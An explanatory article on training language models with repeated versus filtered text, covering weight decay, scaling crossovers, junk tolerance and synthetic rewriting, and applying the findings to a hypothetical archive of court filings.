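In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared training on repeated text directly with training on new text, and found that repeated text loses value sooner than the older formula predicts. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% of new text. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after about four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The older formula puts that point at about 25 passes. Part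 of the gap may arise because Chai and Xiong did not use weight decay, which discourages memorisation by continually shrinking a model's parameters toward zero.

The best number of passes also depends on the amount of text per parameter. When Chai and Xiong trained every model on the same billion tokens of web text, the best number fell from about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grew in proportion to the model's size, the best number stayed close to 4.

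Repetitive text seems to lose its value after fewer passes. Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on each of seven sources. After 16 passes, the loss on computer code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. Loss generally rose more on sources with lower token entropy. Filings were not among the seven sources, but if they follow the same pattern, dockets and forms can be repeated fewer times than court opinions before the loss rises.

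The order of training also matters, because going through each part of the data several times in a row raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with making the same number of passes over the whole dataset. An archive's owner who repeats filings should therefore spread the copies across the training run. These figures are for repeating a whole dataset. Chudnovsky and colleagues found that repeating a small subset hundreds of times can do far more damage.

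A developer who doesn't have enough good filings can also add good text of another kind. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's English web text with Python code, and its average score on 19 language tasks did not fall. For a general-purpose model, adding other good text may be better than repeating the best briefs a tenth time or adding the worst ones.

### Ten passes over a tenth of the text

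Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared repeating good text with adding weaker text. Their larger dataset was a version of RefinedWeb, which consists of web pages filtered by fairly simple rules. The smaller was DCLM's final dataset, which contains the tenth of those pages that its classifier scored highest. At several compute budgets, models trained on ten passes over the smaller set scored higher on average across 22 tasks than models trained on one pass over the larger set, which uses the same number of tokens.

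They got this result only after increasing the weight decay. The table shows scores for models of 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens of the strictly filtered text. A score of 0 means random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Passes | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

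With the usual weight decay, ten passes over a dataset scored 6.1 points lower than one pass over ten times as much equally good text. Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the difference. Someone who compares filters without adjusting weight decay may blame the strict filter for a problem with the training recipe.

Fang and colleagues expect a couple of passes over RefinedWeb to beat many passes over the smaller, strictly filtered set if a developer has far more compute than text.

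They also varied the number of copies of each document. They ranked each document by its classifier score and by its number of copies in the original collection, then used the worse of the two ranks. When they needed about half of the available text, including more copies of higher-ranked documents worked best. When they needed only a few percent of it, including just one copy of each top-ranked document worked slightly better. A similar ranking could suit filings, because a poor quality score would keep cover sheets ranked low however often they recur.

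### A German test with seven passes

German has hundreds of billions of tokens of web text, compared with trillions in English, so a strict filter leaves much less text in German than in English. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) applied three classifiers to 496 million German web pages, to check whether the text was coherent, whether it was informative, and whether it explained things clearly enough for teaching. About 5% of the pages passed all three and formed a core of 28 billion tokens.

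They trained models of 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each and tested them on six German benchmarks.

| Training text | Different tokens | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 100 billion | 1 | 34.4 |
| Coherent pages | 100 billion | 1 | 36.5 |
| Informative pages | 65 billion | 1.5 | 38.0 |
| Educational pages | 33 billion | 3.0 | 38.6 |
| Core | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.2 |
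| Another team's filtered set | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.1 |

Models trained on the core scored 4.9 points higher than models trained on random pages, and the gap was 5.1 points for models with a billion parameters. The core-trained models still led when the researchers doubled the training to 200 billion tokens, which meant 7.2 passes over the core and one pass over random pages. Doubling the training raised the larger model's score by 2.1 points, more than twice the smaller model's gain.

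The last row of the table shows that a strict filter can still choose poor training text. The set in that row was even smaller than the core, but the model trained on it did worse than the one trained on random pages. Aynetdinov and colleagues suspect that the other team used weaker models to judge the pages.

Coherent pages are a fairer comparison than random ones, because almost any developer would remove garbled text. The core scored 2.8 points higher than the coherent pages, and about 70% of that lead came from two sets of school science questions. The core did slightly worse on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. So the study is good evidence that repeating strictly filtered text works at this scale, but the size of the benefit depends on the tests.

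Neither study allowed the weaker text more than one pass. A developer with plenty of compute could repeat that as well.

### The unfiltered pool

Mohri and colleagues asked which dataset gives the best model when a developer has no limit on model size or training time. They applied five filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
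|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million |
| Common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English language | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models of several sizes on each version for many different lengths of time and tuned the weight decay. They measured the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic educational texts, which are all fairly clean. Testing on clean text should have favored filtering, if anything.

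At 15 million parameters, the model trained on the unfiltered pool never caught up with the models trained on data from the four looser filters, even after 100 billion tokens. At 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool gave better results than any of the five filters after enough training. The best model had a billion parameters and was trained on the unfiltered pool. The unfiltered pool went from the worst choice at the lowest compute budgets to the best at the highest. Scores on three question-answering benchmarks followed roughly the same trend, with more noise.

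Fourteen million tokens are far too few for any of these models, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM's text. Training on the unfiltered pool still gave better results. But 100 million tokens is also very little text for a model with a billion parameters by normal standards, so the experiment shows what happens when good text is extremely scarce relative to the size of the model.

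They also tested larger pools, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, to see how much training the unfiltered text needs. A billion-parameter model beat the best result from RefinedWeb after about one pass over the 670-million-token pool, three passes over a pool of 2 billion tokens, and ten passes over a pool of 10 billion. A pool 15 times larger needed about 150 times as much training. An 80-million-parameter model beat RefinedWeb on the smallest pool but never on the largest.

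### Why junk did little harm to large models

The tests with shuffled pages and invented words show how much bad text a large model can tolerate. Mohri and colleagues added up to eight times as much shuffled text as real text. With 15 million parameters, models trained on any of these mixtures did worse than those trained on the real text alone. With 330 million parameters, every mixture except the one with the most shuffled text gave better results than the real text alone after about 11 billion training tokens. Adding the invented words mostly didn't help, but it harmed larger models less.

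One possible explanation is that a large model can handle bad text separately, without disturbing what it has learned from good text. Mohri and colleagues prove this for a much simpler model, which predicts its output through a limited number r of internal directions. If several unrelated kinds of text have strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, the extra error is the sum of the squares of those the model has no room for:

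extra error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

Suppose junk has a strength of 3 and two useful kinds of text have strengths of 2 and 1. A model with one direction uses it for the junk and has an extra error of 2² + 1², or 5. With two directions the extra error is 1. With three it is 0, and the junk does no harm because there is room for everything. A language model is far more complicated, so this only illustrates how size could matter.

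A large model can learn to treat shuffled words as a separate kind of text, but false statements are harder to separate. A page that gives Copenhagen as the capital of France looks like any other page about capitals. To measure how common such errors are, Mohri and colleagues had a language model compare web pages with exam questions on the same subjects. For astronomy questions, the model found an average of 2.0 pages that supported the correct answer and 0.14 that contradicted it.

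Legal filings may be worse in this respect, because lawyers on opposite sides of a case are paid to disagree. Another result from Mohri and colleagues helps to show when a filter could help. They treat a model's answer as a vote among similar training examples. If a share p of the relevant examples point to the right answer, and the filter keeps a fraction T of the right examples and F of the wrong ones, then filtering lowers the loss by

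−ln[p + (1 − p) × F/T]

Suppose half of the briefs on a legal question argue for the position that the courts have rejected. A filter that scores only writing quality keeps well-written briefs from both sides at the same rate, so F/T is 1 and the benefit is zero. A filter that kept briefs for the rejected position half as often as the others would lower the loss by 0.29. The owner could build such a filter by linking each brief to the judge's ruling. Keeping both sides' briefs and putting the ruling in the same training document might be better still, because a model for lawyers should be able to describe the losing arguments too.

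### How far away the crossover is

Mohri and colleagues extrapolated from their smaller pools to the 240 trillion tokens in DCLM's copy of Common Crawl to estimate when unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb. One estimate assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, and the other four passes over the pool. Both put the crossover near 10³⁰ operations.

Using the rule that compute equals six times parameters times tokens, the first estimate implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained on about 42 passes over Common Crawl. The second implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

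| Training run | Operations |
|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Llama 3.1, Meta's largest model of 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Estimate of frontier pretraining that Mohri and colleagues cite | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Forecast for 2030 that they cite | 10²⁹ |
| Projected crossover for all of Common Crawl | 10³⁰ |

The figure for Llama 3.1 follows from its 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The projected crossover is at 2,000 times the estimate of frontier compute and about 26,000 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1. Developers of general-purpose models will therefore need filters for years, unless more efficient training methods let them reach the crossover sooner.

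The projection is very uncertain. In the test with a 10-billion-token pool, the billion-parameter model overtook RefinedWeb at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, and the projected 10³⁰ is more than a billion times that. The pool also had few duplicates because it was small, while the whole of Common Crawl has a great many.

The crossover comes at much less compute for a smaller pool. For a pool of a trillion tokens, about the size of a very large legal archive, a straight line between those two points on logarithmic scales puts it at roughly 10²⁵ operations, which today's largest developers can reach. This is only a rough guess, because the two points involve different ratios of text to parameters and filings differ from web pages. It also assumes that the developer trains only on the archive.

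### Reconciling the results

The studies disagree much less once we account for how much filtered text each model had relative to its size. The table shows the number of unique filtered tokens per parameter.

| Experiment | Parameters | Filtered tokens per parameter | Better text |
|---|---|---|---|
| German core | 350 million | 80 | Filtered |
| German core | 1 billion | 28 | Filtered |
| RefinedWeb from a 10-billion-token pool | 80 million | 16 | Filtered |
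| RefinedWeb from a 670-million-token pool | 15 million | 5.8 | Filtered |
| Ten passes over DCLM's text | 12.6 billion | 2.0 | Filtered, with more weight decay |
| RefinedWeb from a 10-billion-token pool | 1 billion | 1.3 | Unfiltered, after about ten passes |
| RefinedWeb from a 670-million-token pool | 80 million | 1.1 | Unfiltered, after enough training |
| RefinedWeb from a 670-million-token pool | 330 million | 0.26 | Unfiltered, after enough training |

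Filtered text gave better results whenever the model had at least two filtered tokens per parameter, and worse results when it had fewer than about 1.3. This boundary is an inference from eight comparisons with different filters and tests, and none of the studies set out to test it. A simple explanation would be that a model with little good text per parameter soon learns what it can from that text and has capacity left to learn from the rest.

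DCLM's dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens provides 54 tokens per parameter for a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 3.8 for a model with a trillion. Strict filtering of English web text therefore still leaves plenty of data for most models, but barely enough for the largest.

Experiments with images suggest loosening the filter gradually as training gets longer. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained models to match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million pairs. A popular filter that keeps about a tenth of the pool raised average accuracy by 7.5 points when models trained on 128 million pairs, counting repeats. At 450 million, when the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, training on the unfiltered pool gave better results. For accuracy on one standard image test, they estimated that the best tenth of the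 pool was the right choice up to about 100 million pairs, the best 20% up to 350 million, and the best 30% beyond that.

Their formula describes how repetition uses up good data. A number b measures how fast the error falls as a model sees more examples, and it shrinks with every repeat:

b after k repeats = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. The best tenth of the pairs started at 0.18, and the group between the top 30% and 40% started at 0.10. With a τ of 4, for example, the best pairs would fall to 0.09 after four repeats and become less useful than new pairs from the weaker group. In the actual experiment, the two groups also changed places after about four passes. The exact numbers don't apply to text, because these models learn by comparing each pair with many others.

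Goyal and colleagues also found that the weaker groups lost their value faster when repeated, probably because they were less varied. A developer who adds weak filings should therefore not expect many passes over them to be useful.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) provides the best evidence against careless mixing. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies, so they could count exactly how many facts each model stored. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, a model with 100 exposures to each useful fact stored only a twentieth as many of those facts as it did without junk.

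Repeating the useful facts more often reduced the damage. Compared with the same junk-free model, storage fell by a factor of 3 when the model saw each fact 300 times, and by a factor of 1.3 when it saw each fact 1,000 times. This agrees with Mohri and colleagues' finding that a model needs enough size and training to cope with bad text. It also suggests that junk most reduces the storage of rare facts. A leading case appears in thousands of briefs, but the facts of one eviction may appear in only two or three documents, and a model also trained on a lot of junk may never store them.

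Allen-Zhu and Li found that putting a special token at the start of every useful passage reduced the loss of storage from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A website's address at the top of each page can serve the same purpose, because the model learns on its own which sources are rich in facts. The owner of a legal archive could begin each filing with its court, year and document type, such as "opinion" or "complaint". This takes a few tokens per document and might also help a model distinguish a lawyer's claim from a judge's finding, although no one has tested it on filings.

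The broadest study of data quality and scale suggests that no single comparison of datasets is reliable. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) prepared 23 versions of Common Crawl text and trained more than 2,000 models on them, with up to 8 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Each version had its own scaling curve, and the curves often crossed, so the best version for a small model was often not the best for a large one. The ranking also changed depending on whether compute, model size or the amount of text was the limit. Some of the paper's strongest claims, such as a hundredfold reduction in compute from removing exact duplicates, rely on fitted curves and are much less certain than the general finding that rankings change.

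### Rewriting weak text

A developer can have a language model rewrite a weak document instead of discarding it or using it as it is. Nine of the versions that Ardalani and colleagues prepared contained rewritten text. The language model had made web pages clearer in some versions and had turned them into textbook chapters or questions and answers in others. Mixtures of rewritten and original text gave better results than either kind alone.

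The best mixture changed with scale. The table shows the loss that the fitted formulas give for question-and-answer text, first near the limits of the experiments and then at the size of Llama 3.1.

| Training text | 8 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 2.99 | 1.80 |
| One-third rewritten | 2.56 | 1.66 |
| Two-thirds rewritten | 2.43 | 1.72 |
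| Rewritten only | 2.57 | 1.71 |

Rewriting helps a great deal at the smaller size. At the larger size the advantage shrinks, and the mixture with more original text does best. The losses in the second column are extrapolated far beyond any model trained, so the order of the rows is uncertain. Still, the result fits the other evidence that large models get more out of raw text.

A rewritten motion could leave out most of the boilerplate and state the facts, the legal question and the ruling in a few paragraphs. This would make better use of a limited token budget, and several different versions might teach more than several identical copies. But the language model could change a fact or invent a citation when rewriting. Changing a 50-minute traffic stop to 15 minutes, for example, could reverse the lesson of the case. The owner should use software to check that every date, amount and citation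 in the new version appears in the original, and should keep the original in the training set.

A quality classifier is unreliable for rewritten text, because changing only a page's style can get it past FineWeb-Edu's filter. It is safer to train a model on the rewritten text and measure its loss on held-out original filings.

Chai and Xiong tested a way to vary repeated text that takes much less computation than rewriting it. They kept the words the same but split them into tokens differently on each pass. This raised loss slightly in runs of up to four passes and lowered it in runs of eight or more. At 16 passes it removed about three-quarters of the damage from repetition. The method can't repair a bad document, but it also can't introduce false facts.

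### A rule for the archive

The rule below is an inference from these studies, none of which trained models on court filings at different levels of filtering. It uses the ratio of the number of tokens of filings that the training run needs to the number that the strict filter keeps. If the ratio is four or less, the owner can keep the filter and repeat the text as necessary. If it is more than four, the owner can lower the filter's threshold until the ratio falls to about four. With more weight decay, a higher ratio may work, perhaps up to ten.

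The table applies this to an archive of 900 billion tokens, with filings at 5% of the training text. It assumes the developer has enough good text on other subjects for the remaining 95%.

| | Small run | Very large run |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| Training tokens | 100 billion | 20 trillion |
| Operations | 6 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Filings needed | 5 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
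| Passes over the best 10% (90 billion tokens) | 0.06 | 11 |
| Passes over the best 30% (270 billion tokens) | 0.02 | 3.7 |
| Passes over the whole archive | 0.006 | 1.1 |

In the small run, the developer needs less than 6% of the best tenth of the filings, so it has no reason to repeat filings or add weaker ones. It can also choose filings from a range of courts, subjects and document types. Low-quality text also harms small models the most.

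In the very large run, the best tenth would need 11 passes, which is probably too many for templated text, while the best 30% would need fewer than four. Within that 30%, the developer could give the best opinions and briefs six passes and the weakest only one or two. Using the whole archive once is also defensible at this size, especially if each document is labeled with its source. Unreadable scans and surplus exact copies should stay out at either size, because removing them takes little effort and nothing suggests that it would hurt a model at these budgets.

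The owner can check the choice with a small trial that scales down the archive by the same factor as the model. For the very large run, the trial would use a model with a billion parameters, 20 billion training tokens and a random thousandth of the archive, or 900 million tokens. The trial then has the same number of passes and the same amount of text per parameter as the full run. Comparing the best 10%, the best 30% and the whole sample requires training three such models, each with a millionth of the full run's compute. If the small models had access to the entire archive instead, they would never repeat a filing, and the strictest filter would look better than it will in the full run.
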